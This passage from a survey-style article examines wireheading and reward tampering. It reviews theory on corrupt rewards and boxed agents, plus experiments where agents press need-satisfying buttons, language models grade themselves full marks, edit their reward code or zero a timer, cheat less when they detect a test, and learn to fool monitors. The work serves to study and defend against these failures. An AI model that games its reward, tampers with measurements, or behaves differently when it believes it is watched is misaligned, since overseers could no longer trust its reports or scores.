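$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The agent sees only the observed reward $\hat R(s)$. Everitt and colleagues judge it by its regret, how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew all these functions from the start.

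Suppose the robot can stay in any of three rooms, and either the shower or the kitchen gives a false reward:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if the shower is corrupt | True reward if the kitchen is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises observed reward stands in the shower. If the shower is corrupt, the robot loses 0.8 per step compared with staying in the kitchen. Moving to the kitchen is just as risky, because the robot loses 0.8 per step there if the kitchen is the corrupt room.

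Exploring won't help, because the robot observes the same rewards in both cases. The two possible true rewards for each room add up to 1, so whatever the robot does, its regrets in the two cases add up to 0.8 per step, and at least one of them must be 0.4 or more. The robot can guarantee no worse than this by tossing a coin to choose between the kitchen and the shower.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, each process has a counterpart with the same observations but reversed true rewards. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

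Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward. This holds even in a world where only a few states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. The agent cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it usually settles on whichever observed value seems the best sign of a high true reward. If a corrupt state has that value, the agent stays there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the average regret of either agent can be as high as 0.99 per step.

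### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it never gets evidence against the false reading. With decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can learn about the value of another. At each step, the agent receives a report about one randomly chosen state $s'$. The reported reward, $\hat R_s(s')$, can depend on the agent's current state $s$ as well as on $s'$.

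Suppose the robot can ask a person about any room from any room, and it knows that at most one room garbles the answers. In the kitchen and the hall, it hears that the shower is worth 0. In the shower, it hears that the shower is worth 1. The majority must be right, so the robot goes to the kitchen.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to travel between all the states can learn every true reward this way in finite expected time if, for each state, it gets either a report from somewhere known to be safe or reports from more than $2q$ places. Here $q$ is the largest number of those places that could be corrupt, so three rooms are just enough when $q = 1$. The average regret per step of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero.

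The majority vote works because the errors depend on where the robot is standing. If the person were wrong about showers, the robot would hear the same mistake in every room and the vote would fail. It would also fail if the robot could corrupt more rooms itself. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent's actions can change the corruption function.

Cohen also objects to feedback about situations the agent has not been in. The human judges would see only a list of actions and observations, and an advanced agent could think of plans that looked harmless in that form but were not. The agent would learn that a situation is good if it would look good to a judge, which gives it a reason to control what judges see.

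### What the other remedies give up

Everitt and colleagues also propose making the agent optimise less hard. Their quantilising agent visits every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would choose the kitchen or the shower with equal probability, so if the shower is corrupt, its expected true reward is 0.4 instead of 0.

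The method is more useful when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In a small simulated grid with four honest goals and one corrupt tile, quantilising agents earned an average true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77, while a standard learning algorithm earned 0.01. Quantilising agents give up some observed reward, however, and need a great deal of exploration.

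In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses a version of the agent that predicts what a person would do and chooses among the most rewarding of those actions. This should prevent the agent from doing anything a person never would, but only if the prediction is very accurate. A cautious predictor might assign many strange plans a one-in-a-million chance because it cannot rule them out. An agent that picks from the best trillionth of the predicted actions could then choose any of those plans, so it would differ little from an ordinary maximiser.

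Pure imitation avoids the problem, and Cohen would prefer developers to use nothing else. No human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error. But an agent that only imitates people is unlikely to outperform them.

The same problem returns if the agent tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour and then pursues those goals. The agent sees human actions only after a machine has recorded them, so it might conclude that people acted in order to produce those records.

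A pessimistic agent considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the model in which that plan turns out worst. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead. It should eventually do at least as well as the mentor. However, it needs the mentor's time, and the more pessimistic it is, the fewer new strategies it will try.

A short horizon makes the test with the paper less worthwhile. With only five steps left, the agent in the earlier example would need a credence of 47% in the proximal model for the test to be worthwhile. But a short horizon also rules out long-term planning, which is a large part of what people want from such agents. The time limit must also be secure. Cohen points out that an agent that cares only about the next hour might still break the clock if it could do so in an hour and a half, before the signal to stop arrived.

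### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

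BoMAI learns from all earlier episodes but chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current one. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received all of the episode's reward, so taking over the world would not increase that reward.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from the results. The mentor does this less often as BoMAI has less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its initial hypotheses include the true environment and how the mentor actually acts.

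The distinction between outcome and signal is still a problem for BoMAI, which might believe that its real reward is the number in the computer's memory, and somebody could change that number after the episode ended. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having the number changed once the operator has left the room.

To prevent this, the designers make BoMAI favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model with $\ell$ cells of working memory gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so at $\beta = 0.5$ each extra cell halves the weight. An accurate model has to track the room, and Cohen and colleagues assume that also tracking how BoMAI's actions affect the outside world would take more memory. Given this assumption, they prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to models that give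 it a reason to interfere outside the room.

The guarantee covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour, and no real computer could run the algorithm. BoMAI is also useful only insofar as the operator understands what it produces. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues consider this fault tolerable, because operators who discover a bad answer can go back into the room better informed and try again.

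## Do agents trained on reward tamper when they can?

Cohen's argument applies to an agent that sets out to maximise its reward, and researchers disagree about whether training on reward produces such an agent. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually does not. In reinforcement learning, a reward makes the choices that led to it more likely in similar situations. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, it gets better at spotting rubbish and picking it up. It can learn this without thinking about reward. Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to seek reward than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to seek blue walls.

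Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. A robot that earns a lot of reward by tidying doesn't qualify unless it would also stop tidying to press its own reward button. Turner expects a robot that understood the button to leave it alone. The robot's training has taught it to pursue tidying, and pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, so it would put away less rubbish later. He makes an exception for a robot that presses the button by accident early in training, since the reward would then encourage it to press again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

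One objection is that training favours the agents that collect the most reward. Turner replies that it equally favours agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training equally favours agents that seek red objects and agents that seek reward. He later limited his claim to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly in response to its rewards, without modelling its environment.

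A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that even these methods can produce an agent that pursues reward. Suppose a neural network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A network with no inputs learns to choose left, and keeps choosing left after somebody swaps the levers. Trained by the same method, a network that has a memory and can see its past rewards can learn to work out which lever gives reward and choose it. After a swap, it tries the wrong lever a few times and then switches, with no further training. Cohen's example of an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games makes a similar point.

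The lever task can't distinguish between the two views, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task and the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. A better test would give the agent an opportunity to tamper that it never encountered in training. An agent that pursues reward should tamper once it understands the opportunity. On Turner's account, the agent should ignore the opportunity unless it has already been rewarded for tampering or something much like it.

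### A button that satisfies the agent's needs

Most experiments let the agent tamper during training, which is the case Turner warned about. The most detailed is in Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), where agents work in small grid puzzles. In one, DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 minus a small time penalty, so a solution in 17 steps earns 0.976.

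Metoyer added a second reward, modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. It falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The sum of the squares of the needs is the agent's drive, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

$$D_t = \sum_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

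The drive starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the agent picks up the key immediately, one need drops from 0.5 to 0 and the agent earns a reward of 0.25. When the needs grow, the drive rises and the reward is negative.

In some runs, the agent also had a button, an action that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it tampers with the input to the reward function but doesn't change the function itself.

It might seem that an agent could press the button forever and collect unlimited reward. It cannot, because the rewards telescope. Each step's final drive is the next step's starting drive, so everything between the first and the last cancels out:

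$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

The first press gives the agent a reward of 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each need reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive reaches 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 in reward over those steps, and a second press only recovers that loss. Metoyer proves that the limit of 0.75 still holds if the agent discounts future rewards.

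An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Metoyer examined 200 layouts of DoorKey and found a much better plan for every one. The agent presses the button at the start, solves the puzzle, and in some cases presses again just before reaching the goal. With a discount of 1% per step, this plan is worth at least 1.462. A press takes only one step, so tampering hardly interferes with solving the puzzle.

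The button adds little to the best plan, because an agent relieves its needs in the course of solving the puzzle. In a simplified version of the puzzle, the optimal agent gains only 0.012 from having the button when needs grow by 1/160 per step, and 0.048 when they grow by 1/40.

### What the trained agents did instead

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run, and counted a run as solving the puzzle if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time by the end. For DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs solved the puzzle without the button, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second puzzle, KeyCorridor, the button reduced successful runs from 20 of 20 to 0.

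The agents that failed at DoorKey made close to random choices rather than pressing the button constantly. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them. A random agent would press the button on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 27% or 19% when needs grew faster, depending on a setting of the algorithm. These presses were enough to earn 93–96% of the maximum reward from needs, but the agents' total reward was less than half of what the best plan would have earned.

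Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which probably keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75 without any skill. To earn more of the needs reward, the agent mostly has to learn when to press, and these frequent small rewards may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records are consistent with this. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early. But it had made real progress in learning to reach the goal in only 7 of the 77 runs that then failed.

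This result weakens the reassurance from proving that the best plan under a reward does the job and that no tampering can beat it. A designer could prove both about this reward and still end up with an agent that never learns the job. The result does not show that PPO produces reward optimisers, since an agent that maximised its reward would have solved the puzzle.

Charging for each press solved the problem. These are the results for DoorKey with the slower growth rate, using 20 runs at each cost:

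| Cost per press | Runs that solved the puzzle | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

In the simplified puzzle, an optimal agent stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01, the trained agents typically pressed 27 times per episode, which lost them 0.27 in reward but left most of the reward from needs. At a penalty of 0.1, pressing as often would have lost them 2.70, far more than the total reward available from needs. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed at that penalty. The trained agents' threshold could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1, because no run used a penalty in between.

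The needs reward helped as long as the agent could not fill its own needs. With only the reward for reaching the goal, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. Adding the needs reward raised this to 20, but then also adding the button lowered it to 1. Designers often add rewards like this to help an agent explore, so the comparison is relevant beyond this puzzle. However, Metoyer tested only one learning algorithm and made the button available at every step.

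Some agents without the button found a different exploit. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This exploits a badly chosen measure but isn't tampering, since the agent really does pick up the key. Agents did this in none of the 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but in 18 of 20 at 1/30. At an even faster rate, agents with this habit lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode on the needs reward, because their other two needs stayed close to the maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents developed the habit early in training and then almost always stopped.

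### Earlier tests in simulated worlds

In most older experiments, tampering was the agent's best option. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added three tiles to the *AIXIjs* maze, which already had a tile that let the agent set its reward to an enormous number. The first new tile rewrote the reward function so that every square gave the maximum reward. The second replaced the agent's observations, so that it seemed to be surrounded by gold wherever it went. The third had the same effect, but did it by altering the program that produced the observations.

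The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 squares. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed it. Majha and colleagues gave their agents a procedure for searching possible plans and the layout of the maze, except for the position of the reward dispenser. The results therefore confirm what a reward-maximising planner does, but they cannot show whether training on reward would produce one.

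Two 2020 DeepMind papers used agents that learned. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built a three-dimensional world where an agent is supposed to collect apples. The agent's feedback passes through blocks in that world, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing them. In a companion paper on decoupled approval, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues found that standard agents learned to push the blocks and neglect the apples.

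Their remedy was to have a supervisor rate individual actions, and to let the agent ask about one action while it performed another, chosen independently. If the agent pushes the blocks while asking about walking towards an apple, the false high rating goes to the walking. Pushing the blocks gets no special credit, so training doesn't favour it. Agents trained this way kept collecting apples. The method resembles the decoupled feedback that Everitt and colleagues proposed for corrupt rewards, and it has a similar weakness. If tampering could raise the ratings of some actions more than others, the agent might still learn to tamper.

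### Language models that mark their own work

A language model can get stuck much as Metoyer's agents did. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 in which the score leaves out something the designers care about. The models exploited the flaws, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this behaviour. According to Metoyer's summary of the work, the models settled on strategies that brought quick rewards before they discovered safer ones. Encouraging them to act slightly more randomly had no effect, and encouraging much more randomness destabilised the training. In at least one of these puzzles, however, the exploit also earned more reward, unlike in DoorKey.

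In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting gave models direct control of the measurement. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, do single-digit arithmetic and classify film reviews. In the first version, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the third, the grade the model gave itself was used as its reward.

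In the third version, the model's best strategy is to award itself full marks. If honest grading earns at most $r$ per answer on average, full marks earn at least $1 - r$ more. The models learned this strategy within 500 rounds of training. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while the outside measure of their quality fell to about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when Llama was trained on the outside reward.

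Comparing the second and third versions shows how much of the inflation the reward caused. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded the true quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, which shows that a model can tamper with its score and keep doing the task.

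Turner could accept all of this. Every high grade led directly to a high reward, so training taught the models to give high grades, whether or not they had any notion of reward. The drop in summary quality is also unsurprising, because in the third version answer quality did not affect the reward.

### From passing tests to changing the reward

When people say that a language model "hacks" its reward, they usually mean something less direct than tampering. A model that has to write a program may find out which answers the tests expect and write those answers into the code. The test results are accurate, since the outputs do match, but they are poor evidence that the program works. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that almost all the known cases are of this kind, and that they do not contradict his original claim, which was about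 agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

One case in the replies to that essay is harder to classify. A model that had to speed up a function overwrote the timer to report zero. One commenter compares the timer to a camera, and by that comparison the model clearly tampered with a sensor. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes tampering with the inputs to a reward function, as in this case, from changing the function and from directly setting the signal the learning algorithm receives. An agent that does the first may not try to do the other two.

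In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether one kind of cheating leads to another. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery. They then gave it the chance to edit the program that calculated its reward, a chance it had never had in training. It did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view, since the model almost always left an obviously faulty reward alone. But the two sides make different predictions about opportunities that training has not rewarded, and the model did occasionally take this one.

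Turner has since become less confident. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward at the start of training, so early rewards would reinforce other motives. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so a thought such as "this will score well" can occur early and be reinforced. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not turn a model into a reward optimiser.

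Some respondents doubt that the distinction matters much. A model that does whatever would earn a high score from a grader that hasn't been tampered with will cheat on most of the same tasks as a model that pursues the score itself. The two differ only when the model can alter the score, and after training there may be no score to alter. Others reply that a model that keeps learning during deployment would still have a reward signal. If developers expected the model to pursue that signal, securing the signal would become far more urgent.

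### Models that follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test whether a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

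$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{graders like them}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{graders dislike them})$$

If the first copy used list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that acted only on the leadership's wishes would have a negative gap. Using two copies also rules out the simpler explanation that the articles affected the model merely by mentioning list comprehensions, because both sets of articles discuss them.

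On this test, the gap tended to grow across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap stayed near zero when the test set two authorities other than the grader against each other, such as the user and the leadership. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

The same thing happened in a test of honesty. A model promises its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without that tool. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward task completion. This mattered much less for the early version.

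To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Of the models trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership, each showed the largest gap in favour of whichever it was trained to please, at least on short programming tasks.

These results are harder to reconcile with Turner's account than self-grading is. After the reinforcement learning, the models learned about the graders' preferences from documents and changed their behaviour to match. But the experiment gave them no chance to tamper, and a model that follows its grader's preferences may behave well if the grader is good. The experiment also does not show whether the models value the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else.

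### How often models cheat

Models cheat on badly designed tests far more often than Denison's model edited its reward. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that, on tasks designed to have exploitable flaws, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of attempts and its newer Fable 5.2 in about 10%, with most of Fable's cheating on two tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are much less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

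These rates come from tasks that invite cheating, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use. They may also be too low even for such tasks. On one of the two tasks where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and the rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A model that recognises the usual signs of a test may therefore look more honest than it is. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have a flaw, and it sometimes misreported the numbers it had used in its solutions. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

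Signs of the same awareness also appear during training. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The model did not necessarily cheat in those episodes, but it represented something about how its work would be graded.

Penalising cheating during training can fail because the monitor that detects it is another measurement the model can learn to fool. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to cheat too subtly for the monitor to notice, or to deceive a monitoring model by impersonating it. The paper proposes letting the model learn from the cheating that the monitor detects, but storing what it learns in a separate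 set of parameters and deleting them after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, deleting those parameters also removed kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task.

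## Is a goal about the world safer than a goal about observations?

The goal-seeking delivery robot abandons its delivery because Ring and Orseau's test of whether the goal is met uses only observations, which the delusion box can fake. The robot takes different actions to make the delivery than to use the box, but the test doesn't include actions.

A test that included the agent's actions could tell the two cases apart. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed plan reliably does the job, there is also a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that plan. Tampering would then earn nothing. But a designer who knew the plan that well could simply program it. Designers need a way to tell whether the job is done, however the agent did it.

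### Inferring the world first

In 2012, Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps, first inferring a model of the world from the history and then scoring the world the model describes. He thinks people do something similar. He cares about his dogs and believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he cannot see or hear them. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing his belief about the dogs.

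In the first step, the agent finds the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname*{argmax}_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce those observations in response to those actions, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's starting weight. The program also has internal states that the agent cannot observe. The second step averages over the possible sequences $z$ of these states:

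$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

If the robot is 95% sure that the parcel is on the right doorstep, and a delivered parcel is worth 1, its utility is 0.95. The robot would not raise this figure by holding a photograph of a parcel in front of its camera, because the model would attribute the new image to the photograph.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps, then a coin toss sets it again. At each step, the agent guesses the bit's next value and scores a point if the guess is right. The agent normally sees the bit, but it can switch on a delusion box that shows whatever the agent chooses.

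An agent that keeps watching is certain of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 points per step. With the box always on, it can only guess at random, and it averages 0.5. The result would be different if the agent scored a point for matching its next reading, because it could make the box show whatever it had guessed:

| What the guess must match | Average score when watching | Average score with the box always on |
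|---|---|---|
| The next reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The hidden bit | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The second step of the calculation removes the agent's incentive to use the box. Under the model, the agent controls the reading while the box is on, so a reading taken then does not change the probabilities $P(z\mid h,q)$. The agent can improve its score only by becoming more certain of the bit, which requires looking at it.

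However, the agent needs to look only once every four steps, when the new value appears. It loses nothing by using the box for the other three. Hibbard acknowledges that, more generally, an agent in a world without chance no longer needs its sensors once it has learned an accurate model, so it has no reason to keep them working. Scoring the inferred world removes the benefit of tampering, but the agent has a reason to avoid tampering only while it still needs information. He also says that his examples do not prove the result for any broad class of agents.

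### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that variable, to a reward, though such a chain does not guarantee an incentive.

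They write the observation as

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the sensors turn that state into an observation. When reward depends on observations, one chain runs from the agent's action through the state to the observation and the reward. This is the honest route. Another chain, $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, runs through the sensors instead.

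One example is a small grid where an agent should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only the four nearby squares, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one square adds a fake diamond to its view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The grid has only one real diamond, so the agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

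Covering the lens also makes it harder for the agent to see where it is going. This discourages tampering, but only if the agent steers by the same camera that determines its reward. If a separate camera determined the reward, the agent could cover that one and still see.

The proposed remedy, which builds on Hibbard's idea, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief state $B_t$. The belief state is the summary of the history that the agent's predictive model uses to forecast observations. It might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal memory of a neural network.

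In the grid, the belief state has to track the real diamond because the fakes can come off. To predict what the agent will see after a fifth fake, the model has to store the diamond's location. If the fakes were permanent and nothing else could reveal the diamond, training the model to predict observations would not reward storing that location, and the remedy could fail.

Computing reward from beliefs also gives the agent a new possible target, its own predictive model. Suppose the belief state is the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function takes the first number as the probability that the diamond is in the goal area. If further training reversed the order of the two numbers, the agent would start to earn reward for keeping the diamond out. An agent that foresees such changes may try to preserve its model, even if its designers want to update it. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider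 an agent that plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. They conclude that this agent has no incentive to influence its model under three assumptions:

- The reward function stays fixed. Whether an agent would rewrite it is a separate question.
- The model is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The agent does not expect to use later versions of its model as evidence about the world.

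These assumptions do not guarantee that the agent will do its job. The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent could gain reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets. The belief state must also contain the agent's progress on the task, which is possible only if the observations sometimes reveal that progress.

### Learning what to want

Both proposals require designers to write a utility function in terms of the agent's own model. That is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy, and harder still if the model is a neural network that nobody can read. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that are uncertain about their utility function. He argued that an agent built to maximise reward will rearrange its environment to get reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted. His alternative has a pool of possible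 utility functions and uses its experience to decide how much weight to give each one. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ ranges over the complete histories that might follow. The agent scores each history with the weights it would have after living through it.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60% chance that the person is at home, and a sandwich is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one. Flying straight home is worth 0.6. If the drone can ask first, and asking subtracts 0.1, then asking is worth 0.9, so being uncertain about its goal gives the drone a reason to find out what the goal is.

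Whether a goal about the world is safer depends largely on the rule $P(u\mid h)$ that links experience to utility. The agent never observes the true utility, so it cannot learn this rule from data, and its designers must supply it. If the drone's rule treated every message about the person's location as true, and home was the easier trip, the drone could benefit from forging a message that gave the location as home. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identifies conditions under which an agent has such a motive to influence which values it learns, and describes an "indifferent" agent that does not.

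### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies Dewey's idea to reward, treating reward as evidence about which utility function is correct. This alone doesn't stop the agent from behaving exactly like a reward-maximising agent. If it takes a reward of 1 in some state as proof that the state is worth 1, its expected utility always equals its reward.

Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. Losing then has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But the agent could lose on purpose and make its reward sensor always read 1. It would take the reading as proof that losing was good, so it would value this plan at 1.

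To prevent this, value reinforcement learning compares two forecasts. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of the state is $r$, according to the agent's weights on the possible utility functions. The agent may choose only actions for which

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. If it loses and jams the sensor, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but it gives only a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. The rule therefore forbids the plan. It permits an honest loss, because both forecasts then give a one-third chance of a reward of 1, but the agent prefers the neutral position.

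Under this rule, the agent cannot expect an action to push its beliefs about utility in any particular direction, although what it then observes can still change them. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not make you think there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. The value of a permitted action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward $r$ no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. A simulation had 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. In it, a reward-maximising agent always chose a setting that reported the maximum reward. In most versions of the simulation, the rule let the other agent choose only honest states.

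With this approach, designers do not have to list every way of tampering, but they do have to make the two forecasts agree in every state where the sensor is honest. In the simulation, two well-chosen honest states were enough to work out the right weights for ten possible utility functions. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it does not rule out harmless tampering. For example, every utility function gives 0 in the neutral position, so the agent could jam its sensor at 0 there without breaking the rule.

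Choosing which utility functions to include is a more serious problem. One candidate might be "the world is as good as the reward sensor reports". This is a state-based utility function, because the sensor is part of the world, but an agent that believed it would jam the sensor. It also fits every reward the agent could receive, true or false, so no reward can disprove it. The designers would have to exclude it or give it a very low starting weight.

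### Does the model contain the right variable?

Hibbard's agent starts with a description of what its goal is about and looks for a match in its learned model. The description could include text, pictures or sounds. His example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. If nothing in the model matches, the agent has no usable goal.

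Even a good goal can be dangerous if the agent's model of the world is wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map labels a highway as its destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading.

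But an inaccurate model can also bring wireheading back. In the example with the hidden bit, the agent learns that the bit and the reading differ by switching the box on for a step or two. When it switches the box off, the old value returns, so something other than the reading must have stored it. If the agent had never tried the box, the bit and the reading would always have agreed, and a simpler model with one variable for both would have fitted the agent's observations just as well. The designers' description would then have matched a variable that stood for what the camera shows as much as for what is there.

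Cohen's agent resolves this ambiguity with a sheet of paper. Here, the agent needs to experiment with tampering before its goal is attached to the model, so designers could make the problem worse by keeping the agent away from the box throughout training.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a world model should represent the hidden state of the world and predict how the environment changes when the agent intervenes, not just predict pixels. A model that met this definition would be a better basis for a goal, but designers would still have to find the right variable inside it. A network trained to predict its observations might not meet the definition.

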